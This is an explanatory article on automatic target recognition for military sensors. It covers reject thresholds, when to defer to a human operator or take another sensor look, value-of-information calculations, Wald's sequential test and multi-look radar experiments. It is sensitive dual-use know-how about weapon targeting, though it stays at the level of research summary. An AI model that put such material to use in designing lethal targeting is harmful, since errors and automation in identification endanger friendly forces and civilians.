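# Deferring to additional sensing instead of to human operators in target identification

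## What can a target recognition system do when it is unsure?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns objects in sensor data to classes, such as vehicle types. The data may come from radar, visible or infrared cameras, laser scanners or sonar. Armed forces want such software because people search slowly. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) cites measurements in which operators using the software acquired targets in about a tenth of the time they needed alone. In most uses, a person still judges what the software marks on the display, but a missile seeker in the last phase of flight works without that check.

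*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on automatic target recognition, describes the usual design. The system receives an image along with the time, the platform's position and altitude, and sometimes a laser range or a report from another sensor. A first stage scans the whole image for anything that stands out. A classifier then discards rocks and bushes and labels what remains. The system reports each object's location with a label and a probability. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces a three-stage version of this design to a system for radar images that Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, proposed in 1993.

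Labels form a tree, in which a T-72 is a kind of tank and a tank is a kind of military vehicle. The classifier may commit to a label at one level, such as "tank", without choosing a more specific one. Engineers call that commitment a declaration. The set of types that a system can identify is its library.

The classifier gives each type in its library a score, and the scores add up to one. Some systems report only the largest, loosely called the confidence. A score of 0.8 should mean that the label is right 80% of the time. This holds if the types are as common as the designers assumed (often, all equally common) and the training images resemble the sensor's current images, but neither condition can be relied on in the field.

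Even a reliable score will often be low after a single look, meaning one observation by one sensor from one position. A distant object covers few pixels of a camera image. Trees hide part of it, rain changes its temperature, and the same tank looks different in infrared at noon and at midnight. Camouflage makes all of this worse. Viewing angle matters a great deal for radar because much of the echo comes from a few strong reflecting points on the vehicle. Zhou and colleagues note that a fairly small turn can change which points dominate.

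Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how recognition accuracy changes with viewing angle, using radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Networks trained at a single downward viewing angle identified 83 to 89 percent of vehicles correctly at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees, and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

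A system is sometimes unsure because its sensor did not record the difference between two targets, and a better classifier cannot recover that difference. Long-range radars, for example, often keep only a one-dimensional profile, the strength of the echo at each distance along the line of sight. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab, 2026) points out that two different targets can give similar profiles from some directions.

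### Declare, reject, ask or look again

Suppose a drone's infrared camera picks up a tracked vehicle at dusk, four kilometres away, with a hedge hiding its lower half. The system's library holds three tracked types: the T-72 tank, which only the enemy uses in this area, the M1 tank, which only friendly forces use, and a civilian bulldozer. The classifier returns 0.60 for the T-72, 0.25 for the M1 and 0.15 for the bulldozer. The commander wants at least 0.90 before the software names anything.

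The software could declare a T-72 anyway. If a system must always answer, no policy makes fewer errors on the same probabilities than picking the most probable type. Here that choice would still be wrong four times in ten, and in most of those cases the vehicle would be a friendly tank. The software could instead use the coarser label "tank", which has a probability of 0.85, but that is still short of 0.90, and the label doesn't distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones.

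Or the software could refuse to name the vehicle, which engineers call a rejection or a non-declaration. C. K. Chow gave the classic treatment in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Write P(k | x) for the probability of type k given the sensor data x. Chow's rule is to reject whenever

max P(k | x) < T

where the maximum runs over all types in the library and T is a threshold between 0 and 1. A system with N types then has N + 1 possible outputs. Raising T buys fewer errors with more rejections, so the right setting depends on what each of them costs. For the vehicle behind the hedge, 0.60 is below 0.90 and the output is "unknown".

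Chow proved that no other rule gives a better trade-off between errors and rejections, provided that the probabilities are exactly right. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, studied the more realistic case where they are not. If a classifier is overconfident about one type and underconfident about another, a single threshold accepts too much of the first and too little of the second, and a separate threshold for each type can do better. On images of English farmland with five crop and soil classes, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's single one at rejection rates of up to 20 percent. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fumera and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the same data they scored, which favours the rule with more thresholds. Still, the best set of separate thresholds can never do worse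 than a single threshold, which is the special case where they are all equal.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates rejection for ambiguity, where the data fit several known classes, from rejection for novelty, where the object is unlike anything in the training set. A confidence threshold handles only ambiguity well. The vehicle behind the hedge looks like a case of ambiguity, but suppose it is really an armoured recovery vehicle, a type missing from the library. The three probabilities must still add up to one even though all three answers are wrong, and one of them could score 0.95.

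In practice, recognition systems can label unfamiliar objects as types they were trained to recognize. *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty 2005), a US Air Force advisory panel report, gives test results for radar-image software at a setting that found 90 percent of real targets. At that setting, the software labeled half of all non-target objects as a target type, and it did the same to 90 percent of non-target vehicles about the size of a target. Those figures are two decades old, but later algorithms have the same problem. Shaya tested networks that had training images at the test angle for all but a few vehicle types. With a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, accuracy on those few types was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when no type had images at the test angle. Most of the errors assigned the vehicle to a type that did have images at that angle.

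*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) examines unknown objects in ordinary photographs that a plain confidence score had accepted with high confidence. A method that also checks whether the image properly supports the label rejected 375 of 388 such cases among aircraft, but only 189 of 281 among birds.

Operator deferral means passing an uncertain case to a human operator. The operator does not necessarily receive better imagery than the software. In the textbook chapter's example, the recogniser receives 120 finely graded frames a second, while the operator watches 30 coarser ones overlaid with annotations. Operators do have knowledge from other sources, such as a radio message that friendly tanks took that road an hour ago. But there are few operators, and Dougherty's panel judged that false alarms from single looks at one-metre resolution were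 up to a hundred times too frequent for analysts to keep up with one Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, at its full coverage rate.

Declaring, rejecting and asking an operator all rely on the sensor data the system already has. A stricter threshold only changes how the system sorts the same probabilities. More training often won't help either. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, when classes overlap because the data lacks some feature, extra training examples don't remove the overlap. An operator with outside knowledge is a partial exception, and so is one who sends the drone closer, though that is really a choice to look again.

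Looking again gives the system new evidence. Suppose the drone flies round the hedge and photographs the vehicle's wheels and tracks, and an image like the new one has probability 0.5 if the vehicle is a T-72, 0.05 if it is an M1 and 0.01 if it is a bulldozer. The system multiplies each old probability by the matching new one and rescales the results to sum to one. Its belief (its current probabilities over the possible identities) becomes 0.96 for the T-72, 0.04 for the M1 and under 0.01 for the bulldozer, which clears the threshold for declaring a T-72. If the wheels had looked like an M1's, with the 0.5 and 0.05 swapped, the probability of an M1 would have risen from 0.25 to 0.80. The M1 would then have been the most probable identity, but the system still could not have declared it because 0.80 is below the threshold.

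That calculation assumes that the errors in the two images are independent, which is doubtful if the drone has barely moved. It also assumes that the target's true type is in the library. If it isn't, further looks can make the system steadily more certain of a wrong identification.

### Three forms of looking again

The simplest form of additional sensing is a second look by the same sensor from nearly the same place, as when a drone holds its course and keeps filming. This works when the problem was temporary, such as dust, a noisy frame, or a hedge that the vehicle is about to clear. If nothing has changed, the new image is nearly a copy of the old one and leads to the same mistakes. These can arise because the recogniser relies on the ground around the vehicle, which will look the same the second time. On MSTAR, a widely used public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, Shaya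 blanked out the middle of every image and trained a network on the strip of ground around the edge. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

Getting a better view takes more effort, since the platform has to move to a new angle, move closer or switch to a finer resolution. Dougherty describes a two-step version called alert/confirm cueing, in which a sensor with wide coverage and coarse resolution passes a location to a sharper sensor with a narrow field of view. The first sensor has to send little more than the location, so the two can be on different aircraft.

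A target recognition system seems to gain more from several looks at a target when it knows the angle each was taken from. Brient and colleagues trained classifiers on radar profiles of individual ships, first using one profile at a time and then using sequences. On their more reliable dataset, of 93 ships, accuracy rose from 74 percent with one profile to about 80 percent with a sequence. When the classifier also received the viewing angles, accuracy was 79 percent with one profile and 87 to 91 percent with a sequence. On their other dataset, sequences without angles did no better than single profiles, and some did far worse. Adding angles raised accuracy there to around 95 percent, but Brient and colleagues suspect that the network partly learned which ships tend to appear at which angles.

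The third form uses a different modality, meaning a different physical kind of sensing. Ratches suggests that an unattended acoustic sensor could confirm to a tank's computer that a mark on its infrared image is another tank. Engine noise would also help with the vehicle behind the hedge, because the M1 runs on a gas turbine, while the T-72 and most bulldozers have diesels. A clear diesel sound would rule out the M1 and leave the T-72 at 0.80 and the bulldozer at 0.20. The system would no longer be worried about hitting a friendly tank, but the estimated chance of hitting a civilian would be slightly higher. A second modality is attractive because different things fool different sensors. In 2005 Dougherty's panel thought that adding one should reduce false alarms, but it had no figures for the benefit and expected difficulty in aligning the images and weighing one kind of evidence against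 another.

Sensor management is the automatic or assisted choice of what each sensor observes next, and in which mode. It developed within data fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors into one picture. In the late 1980s a working group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a US defence research body, divided fusion into levels. The lowest estimates where each object is and what it is, and the next two assess the situation and the threat. The fourth, process refinement, monitors the results and redirects the sensors to improve them, so doubt about an object leads to new instructions for a sensor. The textbook chapter allows for the same feedback within a single ATR system, which can make its sensor turn, switch modes or change its exposure time.

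*A Hybrid Model-Based and Model-Free Framework for Active Multi-View Viewpoint Optimization* (2026) describes sonar software that picks successive positions around an underwater object and stops once it is confident enough. In one sample run it stopped after two steps, while in another the early views were ambiguous and it kept moving. These runs are illustrations rather than statistics, but they show how the software takes few views of easy objects and more of hard ones, instead of a fixed number for every object.

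### Type, side and the decision to engage

Suppose that, after the sensor moves round the hedge, the software identifies the vehicle as a T-72 tank. This gives the vehicle's type, but armed forces usually also need to know which side it belongs to. Combat identification is the military process of establishing whether a detected object is friendly, hostile, neutral or civilian, and often what type it is.

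Cooperative methods rely on the object to answer. A radio set sends a coded query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft or vehicle replies. A valid reply is good evidence that the object is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since the transponder may have failed or the object may be a civilian vehicle that never carried one. Non-cooperative methods, which include automatic target recognition (ATR), need no reply because they recognise the object from its signature, meaning its shape, heat, sound or radar echo.

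A target's signature is better evidence of its type than of its side. The textbook chapter lists the enemy T-72 and the NATO T-72 as an awkward case for any scheme of classes. In the invented example, the type indicated the side only because just one army used T-72s in the area. Without that assumption, a system with a belief of 0.96 in "T-72" is almost as unsure as before whether the target is a friend or an enemy. More images of the wheels will not help, but a view that could show markings on the turret might.

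Correctly identifying an object's type and side does not settle whether to attack it. The tank behind the hedge may be hostile but parked beside an occupied farmhouse, and the commander has to weigh that even when the identification is highly confident. Dougherty's panel treated targeting, which it defined as designating an object as a target and choosing what to do to it, as strictly a human decision in which ATR had no direct role. In the panel's account, the software finds and identifies the object before that decision, then finds it again and guides a weapon to it afterward. How much human judgement the law requires between those steps is a separate dispute.

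## When is another look worth its cost?

Another look is worth taking if, on average, it costs less than the mistakes it would prevent. A system can calculate this from its probability estimates for what the object is, the cost of each kind of mistake, and the accuracy and cost of the look.

### The value of one look

Suppose a system gives an object a probability of 0.7 of being hostile. Declaring it hostile when it is not costs 100, because somebody may then attack a friend or a civilian. Missing a hostile object costs 30, and correct decisions cost nothing. (The figures are invented and the units don't matter, as long as everything uses the same ones.)

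If the system declares the object hostile now, the expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If it withholds the declaration, the expected cost is 0.7 × 30 = 21. Withholding has the lower expected cost even though the object is probably hostile. With these costs, declaring is better only when the probability that the object is hostile exceeds 100/130, or about 0.77.

In general, let b(k) be the system's belief in identity k, and let C(d, k) be the cost of making decision d when the truth is k. The best decision available now has an expected cost of

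R(b) = min over d of Σₖ b(k) C(d, k)

A new look produces some report z, and Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

b_z(k) = P(z | k) b(k) / P(z), where P(z) = Σⱼ P(z | j) b(j)

This is the same multiplying and rescaling as in the example of the drone and the hedge. Before the look, nobody knows which report will come. The system therefore works out the best decision for each possible report and averages the costs, weighting each report by its probability. The value of information is the expected saving:

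value of information = R(b) − Σ_z P(z) R(b_z)

The system should look again if this value exceeds the cost of looking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces the rule to a 1966 paper by Howard.

Now suppose a new look would be right 90% of the time, whatever the object is. The alternative is an operator who studies the old image and is right 80% of the time. The table gives the possible reports from each.

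| Report | Chance of this report | Probability of hostile afterwards | Best decision | Expected cost of that decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New look: hostile | 0.66 | 0.95 | Declare | 4.5 |
| New look: not hostile | 0.34 | 0.21 | Withhold | 6.2 |
| Operator: hostile | 0.62 | 0.90 | Declare | 9.7 |
| Operator: not hostile | 0.38 | 0.37 | Withhold | 11.1 |

Averaging the two rows for the new look gives an expected cost of 5.1, compared with 21 for deciding now. The look therefore reduces the expected cost by 15.9, and the system should take it whenever the look itself costs less than that.

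Another look has value only if it could change the decision. If the look were right only 55% of the time, a report of "hostile" would raise the probability from 0.70 to 0.74. That is still below the 0.77 threshold, so the system would withhold either way.

The value of information can't be negative if the probabilities are correct, because the system can always ignore the report. Wrong probabilities can make an extra look harmful. If the system treats a look as 90% accurate when the true figure is 55%, it will follow the reports, and its average loss from mistakes will be 23, compared with 21 without the look.

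In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, Ralston (1999) applied the first part of this calculation to air defence, choosing the decision with the least expected harm given the evidence in hand. His method uses a table for each sensor of how often it gives each report for friendly and for hostile aircraft. It multiplies the probabilities from the sensors, which assumes their errors are independent, and compares the result with thresholds. The thresholds depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common hostile aircraft are.

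Ralston's invented example has four sensors, including a transponder query and a visual sighting. When 90 percent of aircraft were friendly, the policy with the lowest expected loss applied the label "hostile" to 13 percent of hostile aircraft and 0.06 percent of friendly ones. When 99 percent were friendly, no combination of sensor reports justified that label. The sensors then had no value for deciding whether to engage, although they still helped to choose between milder labels such as "unknown, assume enemy".

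Ralston thought that accurate sensor tables would probably be the hardest input to get, because sensor performance changes with range, altitude and viewing angle. He also thought that estimates of how serious mistakes are would always depend partly on commanders' subjective judgement. His method uses whatever reports have arrived and assigns no penalty to getting another.

Wang, Hussein and colleagues, in *Cost-Aware Bayesian Sequential Decision-Making for Domain Search and Object Classification*, did include a penalty for each observation. They simulated a sensor that searches a grid of cells, each of which is empty or holds one of two kinds of object. In their example, the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.05 for an observation, and the sensor is right 70 to 80 percent of the time. The software compares the penalty for deciding now with the penalty for deciding after one more observation,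 two more, and so on, and repeats the comparison after every observation.

For searches over many cells, Wang and colleagues assigned each look a penalty proportional to the remaining uncertainty about where objects are. The penalty is high early in the mission, when staying on one cell means neglecting a large unsearched area, so the sensor decides quickly. Later the penalty falls and the sensor can look longer. This penalty represents the value of what the sensor could have done elsewhere. For a real look, it would also have to include delay and exposure to enemy fire.

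### Another look or an operator?

Asking the operator in the table cuts the expected cost from 21 to 10.2 if his errors are independent of those behind the system's original belief. His answer is therefore worth 10.8, compared with 15.9 for the look. The look is better unless it costs at least 5.1 more than asking him. For example, if asking costs 1, the look is better if it costs less than 6.1.

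Once the system has taken the look, asking this operator gains nothing, because his answer can never change the decision. If the look indicated "hostile", the probability that the target is hostile is 0.95, and an operator who disagrees lowers it to 0.84. That is still above the 0.77 threshold, so the system declares anyway. If the look indicated "not hostile", the probability is 0.21, and an operator who disagrees raises it only to 0.51, so the system still withholds.

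If the system asks the operator first, however, a look afterwards still cuts the expected cost from 10.2 to 5.1, because the look's report outweighs the operator's answer whenever they disagree.

These results depend on the operator's accuracy. He could overturn a look that indicated "hostile" if he were right more than about 86 percent of the time, and one that indicated "not hostile" if he were right more than about 93 percent.

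This calculation treats the operator as a second classifier that gives a one-word answer, which leaves out his outside knowledge. He may also notice that the vehicle belongs to no type in the library, or doubt the starting figure of 0.7. But he is looking at the same image the software used, so a shadow that caused the software to err may well cause him to err too, and his answer would then be worth less than 10.8. The new look's errors could also be correlated with the old ones.

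The calculation also treats a person's judgement only as evidence. The rules of engagement may still require a human to approve the declaration, even if that approval never changes the calculated decision. A commander can use the calculation to see that asking this operator would not improve the identification, but not to decide who should be responsible for it.

### Learning whom to ask and what to show them

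A third option is to take the new look and give the image to the operator. If he were right 95% of the time with that image, the expected cost of mistakes would fall to about 2.6, compared with 5.1 when the software reads it alone. Paying for both would make sense if the operator's fee were below about 2.5.

In learning to defer, a computer learns from labelled examples when to pass a case to an expert, who may be a person or another model. Most such methods take the expert's information as given. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, add a choice of what extra information, or "advice", the expert receives. For an input x, the expected cost of choosing expert j and source k is

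cost(j, k | x) = E[loss of expert j using source k | x] + βⱼ + γₖ

Here βⱼ is the expert's fee and γₖ is the fee for the information, which is zero if none is bought. The Bayes-optimal rule, the best possible if the true probabilities were known, finds the source that gives each expert the lowest sum of expected loss and fees, then picks the expert with the lowest sum. For a given expert, a source is worth buying exactly when it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee. This is the value-of-information rule again, applied separately to each expert because an image that helps an analyst may do little for a classifier.

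This rule is hard to learn from data. A training algorithm adjusts a system in small steps, but the loss from a choice jumps when the choice changes, so engineers train on a smooth substitute for the true loss. One natural substitute multiplies a smooth loss for the choice of expert by a smooth loss for the choice of source. Montreuil and colleagues prove that training on this product can lead the system to choose the wrong expert.

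In their example, one expert costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while another costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, however, training ranks each expert by 2√(uv), where u and v are the expert's costs without and with advice. This gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so training picks the second, at twice the cost of the best choice. The high cost of the first expert with advice counts against him even though the best choice doesn't use that advice. In target recognition, the same fault could take a case away from a good operator merely because flying a drone round for him would be expensive. More training data would not help, since the fault is in the loss.

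Montreuil and colleagues' replacement estimates the expected loss of every pairing of expert and source, adds the fees and picks the pairing with the lowest total. They tested it on fact-checking and fraud detection. Its average cost was slightly lower than that of a rival method that also scored every pairing, at 0.576 against 0.584 on fact-checking and 0.253 against 0.258 on fraud detection. All the experts were machine models, so the results show little about human operators.

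Collecting training data from people would also be expensive. Standard training needs every expert's answer on every example, although the method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) matched its accuracy with fewer than 40 percent of those queries.

Most of this research assumes that the system adopts an expert's answer unchanged. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, let the system correct the answer. A weather model that always forecasts too high is useful once the system subtracts the bias. The same could apply to an analyst who calls too many vehicles hostile. The researchers' algorithm learns the corrections as it runs, and allows for experts looking worse than they are until it has learned them. On four test streams, it had lower costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

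However, it needs the true outcome after every case. That outcome is normally available for weather forecasts, but after many military identifications nobody finds out what the object was.

Both methods also choose once per case, before seeing any of the information they have chosen to acquire. If the operator in the original example were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, his disagreement after a "hostile" look would bring the probability back down to 0.70 and change the decision to withholding. After a "not hostile" look, his disagreement would raise the probability only to 0.70, and the system would withhold anyway. The sensible policy is to take the look first and consider asking him only if the result is "hostile", but a rule that fixes the expert and the source in advance cannot follow that policy.

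### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald studied decisions of this kind in the 1940s, for an observer who can stop after any look. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running product of how much each report favours one hypothesis over the other:

rₙ = [P(z₁ | hostile) / P(z₁ | not hostile)] × … × [P(zₙ | hostile) / P(zₙ | not hostile)]

The test has two thresholds, A below 1 and B above 1. It declares the object hostile as soon as rₙ reaches B and not hostile as soon as rₙ falls to A. While rₙ is between the two, it takes another look. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), MIT lecture notes, proves that the chance of calling a non-hostile object hostile is at most 1/B and the chance of missing a hostile one is at most A.

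Suppose each look in the running example costs 2 and errors are independent between looks. With 90% accuracy, each "hostile" report multiplies rₙ by 9 and each "not hostile" report divides it by 9. The policy with the lowest expected cost is to keep looking until one kind of report outnumbers the other by two, which corresponds to A = 1/81 and B = 81. The exact formulas in the lecture notes give an error rate of 1 in 82, whether or not the object is hostile, and an average of 2.4 looks. The expected cost is 0.6 for mistakes plus 4.9 for looks, or 5.5 in total.

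Fixing the number of looks in advance gives a higher total, with 7.1 for exactly one look, 8.3 for two and 7.4 for three. Wald's test has a lower total because it stops after two looks if they agree and continues otherwise. A fixed plan would need five looks to make both kinds of mistake as rare.

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with equal or lower error rates can need fewer looks on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whether or not the object is hostile. The lecture notes call this result unexpectedly strong, since one might have thought that a test could need fewer looks at hostile objects if it took more at the others.

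The proof relies on some restrictive conditions. With two hypotheses, the system's belief is a single probability. If looks are also independent and have the same accuracy and cost, and there is no deadline, then a system at 0.7 after ten looks faces the same choice as one that starts at 0.7. The best policy therefore depends only on that probability, and two fixed thresholds are enough.

### When the conditions fail

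A target library usually has more than two types, so the belief consists of several numbers and the boundary between stopping and continuing is no longer a pair of points. A common extension of Wald's test stops when one type is more likely than every other by a set ratio. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reports that this extension is not optimal, but that with suitable thresholds it comes very close when the permitted error rates are small. *Optimal Sequential Multi-class Diagnosis* (2015) reports that, for a large family of standard probability distributions, nobody had published an exactly optimal method for many hypotheses.

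Repeated looks at one vehicle may not be independent either. If they are not, multiplying the ratios counts the same evidence twice, and rₙ reaches a threshold too early. The value of the next look then also depends on where the earlier ones were taken from, which cannot be recovered from the current probability. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe guarantees for dependent observations, but these are approximate and apply as the error rates shrink towards zero.

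Looks can also differ in cost, and Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) point out in *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that the policy with the fewest looks can then be far from the least costly. They show that, for low error rates, the best policies maximise the expected information per unit of expected cost. They apply this ratio to the whole mix of looks, because scoring each kind of look separately can mislead. For example, a low-cost acoustic reading might separate a T-72 from an M1 very efficiently but never separate a T-72 from a diesel bulldozer. A system that always chose the look with the highest individual score would then keep taking acoustic readings and never finish.

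Vershinin and colleagues also find that the total cost grows with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted error rate. When δ is small, each further tenfold cut in δ adds roughly the same amount to the total cost. This assumes that looks are independent and that, for each pair of types, some available look can tell them apart.

Their model also allows the system to abandon a look partway through, losing only the time already spent. This helps when a look that has already taken a long time is likely to take much longer, as when a drone waits for smoke to clear. Switching to another sensor may then take less time than waiting.

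Deadlines change the thresholds. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu study an observer who must decide before a cutoff whose exact time is unknown. They prove that, for a large class of deadlines, the two thresholds should move towards each other over time until they meet and the observer has to decide. Evidence that would call for another look early on can therefore be enough for an immediate decision later.

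Their proof requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for a wrong answer. If it is smaller, the observer may prefer to let time run out, and the range of beliefs in which he keeps looking can widen.

Frazier and Yu draw the deadline from a known distribution that is independent of the evidence. *Balancing Suspense and Surprise* (2016) notes that earlier deadline models also made the deadline independent of which hypothesis is true. This assumption fits combat poorly. A hostile vehicle, unlike a bulldozer, may shoot at the drone, so time tends to run out sooner when a missed identification is dangerous.

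### Planning many steps ahead

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can represent all these complications together. It models an agent that acts repeatedly in a world whose true condition, or state, it cannot see directly. For target identification, the state s includes the object's identity and anything else that matters, such as the object's position and the drone's position and remaining fuel. The actions include every available look, as well as declaring, rejecting and handing the case to an operator.

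The model specifies how likely each new state s′ is after each action a, how likely each report is in that state, and what each action costs. After an action a and a report z, the belief becomes

b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the world may have changed, and the factor in front of it is the Bayes update. (∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one.) The prediction matters because looking can change what happens next. For example, a radar pulse may warn a vehicle's crew, who then drive it under the trees. The method in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* instead assumes that requesting an answer doesn't affect the outcome, just as a forecast doesn't affect the weather.

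Let V(b) be the lowest total cost that the system can expect from belief b onwards, and let c(b, a) be the expected price of look a. Then

V(b) = min { R(b), min over a of [ c(b, a) + Σ_z P(z | b, a) V(b′) ] }

R(b) is still the cost of the best final decision, but handing the case over is now one of the possible decisions. The system stops when R(b) is the smaller term and otherwise takes the look that gives the minimum. Frazier and Yu use an equation of this form for a problem with two hypotheses and a deadline. Vershinin and colleagues note that having different costs for different looks is enough to make the problem a POMDP.

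The one-look rule has R where this equation has V on the right-hand side. It assumes that the system must decide immediately after the look, so it can stop too soon. In the example where each look costs 2, suppose the first report is "not hostile" and the probability falls to 0.21. Another look seems worthless, because even a "hostile" report would only bring the probability back to 0.70, and the system would still withhold. The one-look rule therefore stops, at an expected cost of 6.2. But at 0.70 a further look is very valuable, so a system that plans ahead keeps looking after the first report, which reduces the expected cost from 6.2 to 4.1, including the cost of the additional looks.

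The same equation can include an operator in two ways. The system can treat the operator's answer as one more report and carry on, or it can hand over the case entirely. Either way, it can see what another look shows before deciding whether to involve the operator. Waiting is risky, however, if something irreversible may happen in the meantime. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* makes this point about software agents, for which help is most useful before an irreversible action.

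The difficulty is computation. With two hypotheses, a belief is a single probability, so Frazier and Yu could divide its range into 999 equal steps and work backwards from the last moment. With ten types and probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are more than four trillion possible beliefs, not counting the positions of the drone or the target. A system in flight can't evaluate them all, so practical planners have to approximate, often by computing only one or a few steps ahead.

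## How much do repeated looks improve identification, and when do they not?

A system usually identifies a vehicle more accurately from several looks than from one, as long as the errors in those looks have different causes. If the same problem affects every look, additional looks make the system more confident but not more accurate.

### The SHARP experiments

After the 1999 war in Kosovo, the US Air Force wanted aircraft to identify moving vehicles at long range and in any weather. In *Bayesian multiple-look updating applied to the SHARP ATR system*, Ressler, Williams and colleagues measured how much repeated radar looks could help. SHARP was an Air Force programme for recognising ground vehicles from one-dimensional radar profiles, the kind of data that Brient and colleagues later used for ships.

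SHARP's library contains template profiles of each vehicle type, one for every half degree of viewing angle. A separate tracker follows the vehicle and estimates which way it is facing. The software compares each new profile with the templates within five degrees of that estimate and keeps the best match for each type. The score is the remaining difference between the profile and the template, so a low score means a close match.

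The original version averaged each type's scores over all the looks and named the type with the lowest average, or rejected the vehicle if that average was too high. Ressler and colleagues instead tried Bayesian updating, multiplying and rescaling as in the drone example. To estimate the likelihood of each score s for each type k, P(s | k), they matched the templates against profiles from separate radar passes over the same vehicles and fitted a bell curve to the scores.

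They also added an "unknown" type for vehicles outside the library. Its likelihood is hard to measure because it depends on which other vehicles happen to be driving through the area, so they improvised. If p is the likelihood for the best-matching type, and p_max is the height of that template's bell curve at its peak, then

P(s | unknown) = p_max − p

A look therefore favours "unknown" over the best-matching type whenever p is less than half of p_max. One such look is weak evidence, but the effect multiplies across looks. If p is 30 percent of p_max on every look, each look multiplies the odds of "unknown" against that type by 7/3, and ten looks multiply them by nearly 4,800.

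The test used nine types of military vehicle of similar size from the MSTAR images, including the T-72, the M1 and a truck. Ressler and colleagues left each type out of the library in turn, tested the system on all nine each time, and averaged the results. Looks were five degrees apart, so ten of them covered 45 degrees of viewing angle.

Ressler and colleagues set the threshold so that the system assigned a library type to 90 percent of the library vehicles, whether or not the type was correct. After ten looks, averaging mistook 32 percent of the vehicles left out of the library for library types, compared with 8 percent for Bayesian updating. They explain that Bayes' rule gives more weight to looks that separate the types clearly, while averaging counts every look equally. But the Bayesian method also had an explicit "unknown" type, which the averaging method lacked, and the experiment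 does not show how much of the gain came from each change.

Averaging did better than turning scores into probabilities when the system had three looks or fewer and had to name more than 60 percent of library vehicles. The conversion adds noise, which takes a few looks to even out. An aircraft that will get only two looks may therefore do better with averaging, the cruder method.

Even 8 percent could be too high in practice. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 vehicles on a road are outside the library and are as hard to reject as those in the test. The system would name 90 of the 100 library vehicles and 72 of the 900 others, so 44 percent of the vehicles it named would not be in the library. With averaging, the figure would be 76 percent.

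The profiles also came from images of parked vehicles, with the surrounding ground cut away. They lack the effects of turning wheels and vibration that a radar would record from a moving vehicle. More broadly, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a newer radar dataset, argues that MSTAR cannot show that the recognition problem is solved, because its data were collected under ideal conditions.

### Fixed and variable numbers of looks

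In the first SHARP design, the system takes a set number of looks and then names or rejects the vehicle. Ressler and colleagues also tested a design that can stop after any look. The system names the vehicle if the probability of a library type passes a threshold, and rejects it if the probability of "unknown" passes the same threshold. Otherwise it takes another look, up to a limit of ten, after which it must name or reject the vehicle.

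This resembles Wald's sequential test, but with several types instead of two hypotheses. In the previous section's invented example, Wald's test needed about half as many looks as a fixed plan with the same error rates. SHARP's gain was much smaller. For the same average number of looks, the variable design correctly named slightly more of the vehicles in the library and wrongly named slightly fewer of the vehicles left out of it. Most of the benefit came at low numbers of looks.

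Ressler and colleagues do not explain why the gain was so small. One likely reason is that the probabilities were noisy. Wald's test assumes that the system knows exactly how strong each piece of evidence is, but SHARP's estimates were roughest in the first few looks, when a variable design makes its quick decisions. Even so, the design could free the radar for other vehicles whenever an easy one needs only two or three looks.

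### What a second or third view adds

More recent experiments also show gains from extra views. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Networked ISAC Enabled Target Recognition Towards Low-Altitude Economy*, simulated mobile-phone base stations that also act as radars to distinguish drones from birds, vehicles and pedestrians. Combining the echoes from several stations made recognition more accurate. Necsoiu (2024), in *Multistatic-Radar RCS-Signature Recognition of Aerial Vehicles*, identified drone types better by using Bayes' rule to combine measurements from several radars over time than by using a single radar.

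Each extra view tends to improve identification less than the one before. In *MVIP* (2025), which used photographs of industrial parts, the second view brought the largest improvement and accuracy levelled off at about five views. Parts under a camera are much easier to photograph than vehicles behind hedges, so the number of useful views may be different for vehicles.

Some of the apparent benefit of combining views comes from the second view being better than the first. In tests reported in *Two-Stage Multi-View Gait Recognition with a Re-Embedding Network* (2026), software that recognises people by how they walk was right 83.5 percent of the time from the front, 95.3 percent from 45 degrees to the side, and 98.3 percent with both views. Using the 45-degree view alone would have captured about four-fifths of the gain from adding it to the front view.

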